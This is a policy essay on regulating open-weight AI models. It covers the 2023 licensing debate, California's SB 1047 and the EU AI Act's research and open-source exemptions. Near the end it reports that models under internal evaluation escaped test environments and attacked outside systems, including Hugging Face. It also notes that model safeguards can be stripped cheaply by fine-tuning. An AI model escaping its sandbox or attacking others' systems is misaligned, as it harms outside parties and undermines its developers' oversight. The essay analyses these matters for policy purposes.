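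LeCun had sounded milder a month earlier in his written testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee (*Testimony of Yann LeCun*, 2023). He praised open development but added that this "doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced". He welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and on standards for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Those duties fall on a model's developer and can apply before any application exists. On this point, his testimony is closer to the position of Anderljung and colleagues than to Ng's.

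Others were more worried about who would control the technology. Howard argued that people with the full model can study it, fine-tune it and use it to build better models, while everyone else gets a narrow service like ChatGPT. He warned that if licensing keeps the full models inside a few companies, their staff could become more powerful than any state, and anyone who wants power will try to join them or steal the weights. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which more than 1,800 people signed, warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power and argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer. The signatories included LeCun, Ng and Bruce Schneier, whose cryptography textbook Karn had used against the export rules. They acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models, so the statement does not demand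 unconditional release. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, later called the concentration of power that Howard and Mozilla feared "digital feudalism".

A person can accept one of these arguments without the others. Someone who fears concentrated power might want strict rules for closed laboratories, and someone who thinks regulation is premature might support licensing in ten years.

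The opponents also differed in how accurately they described what the proposals would regulate. Ng said governments should not "outlaw open source software", but the 2023 proposals did not restrict training libraries or inference code. They did not restrict scientific papers either, so "research and development" in LeCun's complaint can mean only the development of very large models. Howard correctly described the conflict, which is that an open-weight model can't offer the same guarantees as a closed one, even after identical training.

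### Where a rule on uses works and where it fails

Ng's example of a medical device supports his position well. Suppose a company builds a device that questions patients and suggests diagnoses, using a model that somebody else trained. The regulator knows who makes the device, can demand trials on the kind of patients who will use it, and can keep it off the market. None of this depends on whether the model is open or how much compute its training took. The regulator would learn much less from testing the model alone, because the danger depends on what the device is for and how doctors use it. The manufacturer may still need to know how the developer trained the model, which is a reason for the disclosure duty that Howard supports.

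Someone could download an open-weight model, train away its refusals and use it at home to break into a hospital's network. There would be no product to approve and no company serving customers. The break-in is already a crime, but the police may never find the culprit. Anderljung and colleagues argue that use-based rules in general have this problem, because criminals and hostile governments are much harder to regulate than companies in safety-critical industries. The operator of a closed model could at least close the culprit's account, but once the weights are downloaded, the only parties a regulator can easily find are the developer and the website that hosts them.

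Howard proposes protecting the target. If a machine that prints DNA could produce a dangerous pathogen, he would secure those machines, which he considers a much smaller job than policing the world's computers. Anderljung and colleagues also want companies that synthesize DNA to screen their orders. Protecting targets works well when an attacker has to go through a few suppliers, but less well against hacking, because each potential target, such as a hospital, has to find and fix its own flaws. A condition on release has drawbacks too, since it delays all harmless users and does not bind developers abroad.

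Harm can also occur before a model has any customers. Howard disagrees, writing that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity" because a model can't cause harm without being used. A model that is only stored on a disk does no harm, but developers run their models while they build them. Anderljung and colleagues note that companies use new models internally and pay workers to test them long before wide release, and that thieves can take the weights at any time. If a model with internet access broke into an outside server during a test, the server's owner would be harmed while the model was still in development.

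Howard could reply that testing a model is a kind of use, but a rule on uses would then apply inside the laboratory and no longer exempt research and development. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States even though flying them is part of research. On theft, Howard thinks that no security rule will keep such valuable files safe for long, and that locking them up only makes them more tempting. This is a reason to doubt that a development license would succeed, but it does not show that development is harmless.

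Use-based rules therefore work well for harms from a known product but poorly for harms from anonymous users or from the laboratory itself. Rules on frontier models also have gaps. Anderljung and colleagues leave out narrow models, such as one that designs toxic molecules, and they present their proposal as an addition to rules on existing harms. Their proposal also depends on frontier models being expensive to train. They write that if millions of people could build one, it might be better to regulate uses and strengthen defenses. Howard thought this would soon be possible, because volunteers could pool their gaming computers over the internet.

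### The charge of regulatory capture

"They want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety," LeCun said in the Financial Times interview. Regulatory capture happens when established companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. By the end of October 2023 he was accusing Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic by name, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). Critics made similar charges against Anthropic in 2026, during the dispute over Chinese open-weight models. Ng thought that some companies exaggerated the risks of AI because they did not want to compete with open source. Howard argued, without assuming bad motives, that if newcomers must ask permission to build a model as good as the best existing one, the board that grants it will become extremely powerful and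 companies will try to control it.

A rule would be good evidence of regulatory capture if companies had written it themselves and it burdened their rivals heavily while doing little for safety. The evidence from 2023 is mixed. The head of a leading company asked for licenses, and employees of three large companies helped write the most detailed plan. Paperwork that a big company can easily handle can also ruin a small one. But the suggested exemption below 10²⁶ FLOP would have spared every small company and left the full burden on OpenAI and a few others.

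But the exemption would not have helped a large company that gave away models near the frontier, as Meta hoped to do. Under the treatment suggested for models with some severe risks, OpenAI could have kept selling access to its model, while Meta could not have released the weights of an equally capable one. If the plan favored anyone, it favored companies that sell access over those that give models away. Chatham House describes a related complaint, that the industry keeps presenting closed AI as responsible and open models as the risk.

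The critics had interests too. Meta relied on open models such as Llama, as The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* notes. Ng's letter advertised a course made with a company in which his AI Fund had invested. The Mozilla statement's signatories include people from the investment firm a16z and from Mistral and Hugging Face, whose businesses depend on open models. They also include many academics and campaigners with no obvious stake. The other side, too, included people with no obvious stake. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, LeCun was addressing the researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell when he warned on Twitter that regulation could leave a few companies in control of AI. All three had spoken publicly about AI's dangers, and a wish to protect OpenAI's profits does not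 readily explain their warnings.

Altman's own position had changed by the time he returned to the Senate in May 2025. He emphasized innovation and warned against making "a silly mistake", and Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from that of 2023. According to a summary quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". Tech Policy Press reported that he told the senators he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". If licensing had been a plan to shut out rivals, he had given it up. He may have concluded that OpenAI would do better with no rules at all, or he may have changed his mind about the risks or about competition with China, but we can't tell which from his testimony alone.

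Knowing his motives would not settle whether licensing is a good idea. A drug company may support expensive clinical trials because they keep out smaller competitors, and the trials may still catch drugs that would have killed people. A rule should be judged by how much harm it prevents, the burden it imposes, whom it excludes, and whether a less restrictive rule would do as well. A suspicious motive is a reason to check the details, especially the thresholds and exemptions.

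Anderljung and colleagues, who supported licensing, had anticipated much of this criticism. They warned that licenses could concentrate power, that companies could capture the regulator, and that governments could abuse their control over AI. They suggested a waiting period before officials take jobs in the industry, independent experts, subsidies to help small companies comply, and powers to act against market dominance. These measures would make capture less likely, but they do not fully answer Howard's worry about insiders, because a licensed company's staff would still have the unrestricted model and the public would have to trust the regulator to watch them. Rejecting licenses would not give the public the unrestricted model either, since companies can keep their weights private with or without a licensing law.

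### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, but his view of regulation has hardly changed. In January 2026 he said, "Do not regulate research and development," and argued that rules should apply to deployment instead (CFA Institute, 2026). *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* (Richardson, 2026) summarizes his June 23 keynote at a United Nations event on open-source AI in New York, where he said he had tried to interest Meta's leaders in a global open model, but the idea "didn't quite fly". Meta's commercial interests can't fully explain opinions he still holds, though they may have suited those opinions in 2023.

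In New York, LeCun spoke less about research and more about access. In his keynote, which the United Nations has published as an automatic transcript, he argued that people increasingly get their information through AI assistants. He sees a danger to democracy and to smaller languages and cultures if a few American and Chinese companies own all the assistants. The next speaker, Sergio Gago of the software company Cloudera, gave a recent example of such dependence, saying that Europeans had just found themselves unable to use the models Fable and Mythos. LeCun compared restricting access to AI for security reasons to restricting the printing press in the 15th century.

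He also called the dangers "very, very widely overstated". Language models rarely provide anything that is not in a textbook, he said, and building a biological weapon is far harder than finding a recipe. This is a fair answer to the fear that models spread dangerous knowledge, but it is weaker on hacking, where a model can do the work itself, as AISI's tests on simulated networks showed a month later. On hacking, LeCun replied that defenders outnumber attackers and can use the same models to find their own weaknesses. He may well be right in the long run, but defenders need time to fix what they find, which was the reason Anderljung and colleagues gave for delaying some releases. He also conceded that current language models are "intrinsically unsafe", because users can always get around their safety training. This does not worry him because he thinks the models are "not that smart", so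 his case against restrictions depends partly on how capable they are. He said his friend Bengio is much more worried about misuse, including by the companies that make the models.

LeCun's alternative is Project Tapestry, a plan for institutions around the world to train one open model together. Each partner would train on its own data and computers and share only the resulting parameters. Groups from the European Union, India, Japan and elsewhere came to its first workshop in Paris in May 2026. If such a model reached the frontier, regulators enforcing a licensing law like the one Altman proposed would have trouble finding a developer to license, because dozens of partners in different countries would each have done part of the training.

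## California's SB 1047 and the claim that it would end open source

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes. It did not require a license, and Wiener (2024) said in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that he had rejected that idea. Opponents still warned that the bill would destroy open-source AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz predicted in *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha* that open-source research in the United States would be "completely crushed". According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024), Meta told lawmakers that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California". Andrew Ng told Fortune (2024) that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI but that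 this was not one of them. Ng later credited Yann LeCun, among others, with helping to defeat the bill.

Wiener amended the bill several times, so some objections that were correct at first no longer applied to the final version. The State Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

### What the final text required

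The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute figures, but the dollar figures would change only with inflation. The thresholds were the same for open-weight and closed models. Wiener noted that no publicly released model had reached 10²⁶ operations as of July 2024, so the bill was about future models.

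Before training such a model, its developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test whether the model, or versions others might make from it, posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model committing serious crimes with little human supervision, as well as comparably grave harms.

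Before release, the developer had to run the tests and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model. It also had to publish its protocol with sensitive parts removed, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

Only the attorney general could sue over violations of these duties. The penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. It applied only if the violation had caused death, injury or loss of property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages. Anthropic had asked for penalties to be limited to cases of actual or imminent harm. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (Brookings, 2024) argues that this limit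 made the bill much less protective.

### The shutdown duty

Developers who had to be able to shut down every copy of a model could never release its weights, because nobody can switch off a file on a stranger's computer. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, made a related objection in August 2024. She argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024) that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might delete, and that the "kill switch" requirement would devastate the open-source community.

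The bill's early wording supported the objection. The California Legislature's April 16 text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, and all copies and derivatives, on every computer in the possession of "a person". Taken literally, that included anyone who had downloaded the model. Wiener said he had never intended this, and in May he assured developers that the shutdown duty ended once they released a model.

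In June Wiener limited the duty for derivatives, which included unmodified copies, to those "controlled by a developer", but the same definition still listed "a covered model" without that limit. On July 1 he called the amended wording "crystal clear" in a letter to a16z and the start-up investor Y Combinator, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). a16z (2024) correctly pointed out the missing limit in its August 2 reply. Li's essay appeared four days later, so her reading also had some basis in the text. Brookings judges her claim ambiguous for this reason. It also says that versions before June unambiguously required developer control, but the April text does not support this.

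With the wording added by the August amendments, a company that released weights would have had to be able to switch off its own copies but not anyone else's. The bill would also have required operators of very large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, but that requirement would not have covered copies on ordinary machines.

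### Universities and start-ups

Li also wrote that the bill would "deal a death knell to academic AI", although she conceded that academic models were below the threshold and would reach it only if public investment grew. The April text gave more cause for concern because it had no cost threshold and also covered any model trained with enough compute to match the performance expected of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. As training methods improved, a small company might have reached that performance for far less than $100 million.

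By June the bill had its $100 million minimum, but a16z still expected it to apply to many start-ups soon. The firm compared the compute threshold to 1990s export controls on supercomputers, which would cover today's smartphones. This is a good argument against a threshold based on compute alone, but with a minimum cost as well, the law covers fewer models as computing gets cheaper. Once 10²⁶ operations cost $50 million, the law would no longer cover a model trained with that many.

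The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* objected that one company might be regulated permanently while a competitor that trained a model six months later, at lower prices, faced no regulation. The final bill would have covered start-ups only if they spent more than $100 million on computing to train a single model, or more than $10 million to fine-tune one that was already covered. A few might have spent that much, since a16z noted that several companies in its portfolio had raised well over $100 million to pay for training.

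The firm also misread the fine-tuning threshold. It counted three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations, including Llama 3.1 405B, as though the bill would cover them. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and developers had trained these three from scratch with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

The bill may not have covered public universities, because it defined a developer as a "person" and a "person" as an individual or nongovernmental organization. The bill also planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups, if the legislature funded it.

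Li was more persuasive about access. Students learn from open-weight models that companies have paid to train. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that some opponents feared Meta would stop releasing its models to reduce its liability. Universities could then have lost the models they study, even if they had no duties under the bill. How likely this was depended on how far Meta would be liable for what other people did with its weights.

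### Who answers for a stranger's version

Li wrote that if someone misused a model, the bill would hold both that person and the original developer liable. The April text came close to this. It treated every modified copy, however much changed, as a derivative of the original, and exempted only models trained "entirely independently". A dangerous ability counted against the original model even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

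A June amendment transferred responsibility for a model from its original developer to anyone who fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) supported the bill but saw a serious problem with this threshold, because the original developer would have to guarantee the safety of versions that others had fine-tuned with nearly a third as much compute as the smallest covered model. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee concluded. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggested that GPT-4 had been trained on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI said that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is 65 million times less data. The committee's remedy was to let regulators adjust the threshold from 2027.

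The August amendments went further. Nathan Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. As Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explains, people who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would never have any duties. This protected the fine-tuners rather than the company whose model they started from. Two other changes helped that company:

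- it had to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that its model was safe;
- it was responsible only for harm that its model had caused or "materially enabled", so it would not be liable if the culprit could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury for false safety certifications. Y Combinator had said that this penalty could send developers to jail for failing to foresee misuse.

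### One release and three strangers

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens:

6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a company trains a model using 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. At $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, which matches the 2023 estimate of $100 million for a run of 10²⁶, the computing costs $120 million. SB 1047 covers the model. The company publishes the weights, and three people unconnected to it each fine-tune a copy.

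| The stranger's training data | Operations and cost | What the stranger owes | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens, to remove the model's refusals | 2.4 × 10²⁰, $240 | Nothing under the bill | Reasonable care, before release, against changes of this kind |
| 8 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁵, $19 million | Nothing, because the run is below 3 × 10²⁵ operations | The same |
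| 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵, $36 million | All the duties of a developer, starting before the fine-tuning | Its duties for the original model, including a plan for testing whether others could build a dangerous covered model from it |

If the first stranger uses the $240 version to attack a power grid and causes $600 million of damage, the stranger has committed a crime under existing law. To hold the company liable, the attorney general would have to show that it had failed to take reasonable care and that its model had materially enabled the attack. A court would consider how good the company's protocol was, whether staff had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. If the company lost, the penalty for a first violation would be at most $12 million, but the damages could be far higher.

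If the third stranger's model did the damage instead, the attorney general could sue that stranger as a developer. The company would be in a much better position, but the bill did not expressly release it from responsibility for what its own model had enabled.

The final text also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It defines derivatives to include fine-tuned copies that took no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, that leaves out the $240 version. The company's duties would probably still have applied, because its protocol had to deal with all later modifications, which expressly included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

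### How the bill could discourage open release

Wiener answered that nearly all open-source developers would face no requirements, and that the few who did would have the same testing duties as closed companies. He also argued that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer for negligence, so the bill mostly clarified what reasonable care meant. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton endorsed the bill.

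He was right about whom the bill covered directly, but a company can be free to release a model and still decide that doing so would be unwise. In the final text, the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, while the duty to take reasonable care over safeguards extended to derivatives in anyone's hands. An open-weight developer could not rely on request filters or account bans, so it needed safeguards that would survive fine-tuning by strangers. Brookings notes that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore find that releasing a dangerous model openly was not reasonable care, however the developer had trained it.

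Two less noticed clauses would have made open release even harder. One would have voided any contract term that shifted liability to users in exchange for access, so a developer could not have used its license to pass on the risk. The other would have required a developer to file a compliance statement every year while its model remained in public use. The developer of a closed model could have ended this obligation by withdrawing the model, but the developer of an open model apparently could not, because people might keep using copies for decades.

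How much these clauses would have discouraged release depends on what the tests found. Wiener wrote that a developer whose model showed no sign of extremely hazardous abilities would be "in the clear". If a model could help someone make a biological weapon after $240 of fine-tuning, the bill was meant to discourage its release. The harder case is a model whose tests were inconclusive. A cautious lawyer would probably have advised the company to withhold the weights, and researchers and small companies would have lost access to a model that might have been harmless.

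Some opponents described this effect more accurately than a16z did. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* concedes that the bill did not specifically target open-source development, but argues that the bill would affect it. The R Street coalition accepted that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but expected a "gradual legislated phasing out". Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's goals and asked Wiener for changes to protect the open-source community. The law professor Mark Lemley said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that compliance would be "a significant burden" for open-source developers even after the amendments.

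Brookings replies that the bill would have discouraged release only where negligence law did not already demand the same care. a16z argues that existing liability is limited because contracts usually govern the use of software, but the rule it cites concerns purely economic losses, not deaths. The bill would still have added to negligence law, which mostly applies after somebody has been hurt. It would have required written tests in advance, prohibited some releases outright and given the attorney general power to sue.

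The firm also called the bill "blatant regulatory capture". But of the supposed beneficiaries, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill for a different reason. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) criticized it for selecting models by the cost and amount of computing rather than by their actual risks. He warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

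These criticisms lead to different laws. A rule on high-risk settings would regulate uses, as Ng had wanted in 2023, and would be as weak as his approach against anonymous users of downloaded models. A rule for small but dangerous models would still regulate developers, but many more of them than SB 1047 covered. It could require testing by the makers of small open-weight models, whom Wiener had deliberately excluded.

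Newsom did not mention open source. Ng's letter celebrating the veto, *A victory for innovation and open source*, described its effect rather than the governor's stated reason. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols. He did not side with those who thought the state should leave the matter to Washington. In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". Newsom announced that he was working with Li and other researchers, and a year later he signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53.

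## The EU AI Act's exemptions for research and open source

Newsom had objected that SB 1047 applied regardless of where people use a model. The European Union's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI as well as models. It entered into force on August 1, 2024, two months before his veto, and exempts some research and some open-source releases. The research exemption became controversial in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organizations' computer systems.

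### A law with several targets

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior. It allows high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, under strict conditions, and it requires companies to disclose when people are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, most other AI systems carry no additional duties. The Commission is the EU's executive, and its AI Office enforces the rules on models.

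In the Act, an AI system is a working product, such as a chatbot or a diagnostic device. The Act regulates the model inside it separately if that model is general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The invented 70-billion-parameter model would count, since its training took 63 times that much compute. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much compute its training took. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

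The rules on high-risk systems resemble what Ng wanted in 2023, while the rules on models are closer to the proposal of Anderljung and colleagues, but don't require a license. The duties for models fall on a "provider", a developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Under the Act's definitions, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", for money or free of charge. A company that gives away a model's weights has therefore placed the model on the market, but a company that keeps a model inside its laboratory generally has not.

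### The exemptions for research

Article 2 of the Act contains two exemptions for research. One, Article 2(6), covers systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The word "sole" makes the exemption narrow. A model that biologists use only to study proteins would qualify, but it would lose the exemption once a clinic used it to choose treatments. The drafting is also untidy, because the Act defines "putting into service" for systems but not for models.

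Article 2(8) is much broader, exempting any research, testing or development of a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption applies regardless of the developer's motive, the size of the model or any plan to publish the results. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

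Developers must still obey other EU law, and the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Recital 25 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds that researchers should follow recognized ethical and professional standards. This recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's binding articles, helps interpret the law but creates no duty of its own.

Researchers who share their work early may get less protection than they expect. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act applies to many more research projects than the field realizes, and that its exceptions often don't fit how AI researchers work. A group that posts its model and a public demo along with a paper cannot be sure that it is still in the period before release.

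### The exemptions for open source

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licenses, unless they are high-risk, banned, or subject to the disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes. The exemption has very little effect, since nearly all of the Act's duties for systems fall within those exceptions. An open-source spam filter is exempt, but a closed one would have almost no duties either. An open-source program for ranking job applicants is not exempt, because it is high-risk.

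The exemption for models matters more. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition, imposes four duties on every provider of a general-purpose model but exempts open-source providers from two of them. This exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Closed model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
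|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

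To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights, along with information on its architecture and use. The license must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. These conditions are looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition, because the provider can keep the training code secret and need only summarize the training data.

The Commission's guidelines exclude a model from the Act's open-source exemption if its license allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires users above a certain size to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licenses have required large users to get such permission, so a typical Llama model would not qualify even though anyone can download it.

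CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that the provider must not make money from the model either. Under another recital, this includes charging for technical support or using people's personal data for most purposes, but not merely posting a model in an open repository. A start-up that gives away its weights and earns its income from support contracts could therefore lose the exemption. For a small model, it would then have to produce two sets of documents, which is a burden but hardly a reason to stop releasing weights.

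### Why the exemption ends at 10²⁵ FLOP

The open-source exemption is based on the reasoning, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 102*, that a provider already ensures a high level of transparency by publishing the weights and the information on architecture and use. Anyone who wants to build on the model can examine it directly, so there is less need for documentation. But they cannot tell from the weights whose books or photographs were used in training, which is a good reason to keep the duties on copyright and data.

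This reasoning fails for models with dangerous abilities. Publishing a model that can help someone attack a power grid makes it easier to study, but also lets attackers use it. Somebody still has to test it, preferably before release. The Act therefore applies the same duties to open and closed models with systemic risk.

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers equally risky. The threshold is a tenth of SB 1047's and has no minimum training cost, so more models will exceed it as computing gets cheaper, including open-weight models well behind the frontier. The right to contest may help their developers, but only if the Commission is willing to remove the classification from ordinary models as the frontier advances.

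### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the digital omnibus, but kept the wording of the four exemptions. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the regulation delayed the rules on high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, depending on the system, but rolled back nothing already in force.

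One change in the omnibus does affect open-source developers, a ban on AI systems intended to make sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Article 2(12) does not exempt banned systems, so a programmer who releases an open-source image generator has to consider this rule.

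A recital in the Act makes some allowance for open release. Under it, safeguards should withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification", and any later correction should be reasonable given how the developer distributes the system. Retraining a model to remove its refusals is arguably a significant modification, so the original developer might not have to guard against it. SB 1047 would have required more, because its duty of care covered fine-tuning by other people.

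### A university releases a small model

Suppose a university trains a language model with 3 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens and posts the weights. Training takes 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, about a third of the Commission's 10²³ threshold for a general-purpose model, so the Act's duties for such models almost certainly do not apply. The Commission raised the threshold to this level after a public consultation, partly because the examples below it came from academic groups and other non-commercial researchers, whom it did not consider typical of the developers the Act should cover.

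If the university instead trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens, it uses about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, and the model probably counts as general-purpose. The university can still argue that it never placed the model on the market, because giving away a research model is not a commercial activity. That argument is weaker if a company paid for the project or the university sells access to the model.

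A research-only license supports the claim that the model serves only science, but it disqualifies the model from the open-source exemption. A free license keeps that exemption available but weakens the claim about science, because anyone may then use the model commercially. If neither argument about research succeeds, a free license is the safer choice. The university would then owe only a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. These duties are manageable, though the summary may be tedious for a group that collected its data from many places.

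A hospital supplier that builds a diagnostic device on the model would itself have to meet the rules for high-risk systems. The university would not become responsible for the device just because the device uses its model.

### A company releases weights above the threshold

The company in the SB 1047 example trained its model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twelve times the European threshold. Releasing the weights free of charge does not exempt it, because a free release can still be commercial. It has to notify the Commission, prepare all the documents, test the model with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act does not forbid it to publish the weights, but it has to do most of this work first.

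Some duties continue after release, and they suit a hosted service better than a model with open weights. The company must report serious incidents, but it cannot see what others do with their copies of the model. The Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but that would not remove existing copies. As with SB 1047, a cautious company may therefore keep its model closed.

The Act treats people who modify the model more leniently. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become providers only in exceptional cases. The test in the guidelines, as CADE reports it, is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which for this model is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The stranger who spent $36 million on 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of fine-tuning would have had all of a developer's duties under SB 1047. In the EU, that person would probably have none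 of a provider's duties, although the fine-tuning alone used more than three times the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk in a new model. A third is a sensible limit for small models, but for very large ones it allows substantial changes that nobody has to assess.

### A closed laboratory tests an unreleased model

A third developer trains a still larger model and uses its own computers to test the model's hacking skills, with no plans to release it. Article 2(8) appears to exempt the whole project. The developer would not have to give the Commission any documents or a risk assessment, even though the model might be more dangerous than any on sale.

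A similar case arose in July 2026. OpenAI said in a technical report that models had escaped an isolated test environment during internal cybersecurity evaluations and broken into systems belonging to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was responsible for much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI called the models' actions unintended, but Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed several warning signs beforehand. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model under test had reached the internet and attacked three organizations.

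Contrary to what Howard had written in 2023, these incidents harmed outsiders during development. The question is whether the law covers such tests.

### Whether the exemption covers the tests

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue the Act does not cover the tests. The text strongly supports them. Article 2(8) excludes testing before release, the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still in development, and a developer becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, also concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary published by the Chinese business site Huxiu, calls this a structural gap, because developers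 had not released the models that escaped.

The case for applying the Act is easiest to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI described only the other model as internal-only. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market in July, the exemption for testing before release no longer applied to it. OpenAI would then have had to carry out a risk assessment for it, assuming it had systemic risk. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's reporting rules might not cover the internal model that did most of the work.

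For the internal model, supporters of the Commission's powers have to rely on other provisions. Springlex's *Article 55* (2024) reproduces the duty to assess systemic risks, including those that may stem from "the development" of a model. The Commission's guidelines also count a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run. If the duty began only at release, it would come too late to prevent an accident in the laboratory. Opponents can answer that "development" refers to a risk's source, such as poor training data, not to when the duty begins. That answer is plausible, and the lifecycle may be irrelevant for a model that never reaches the market.

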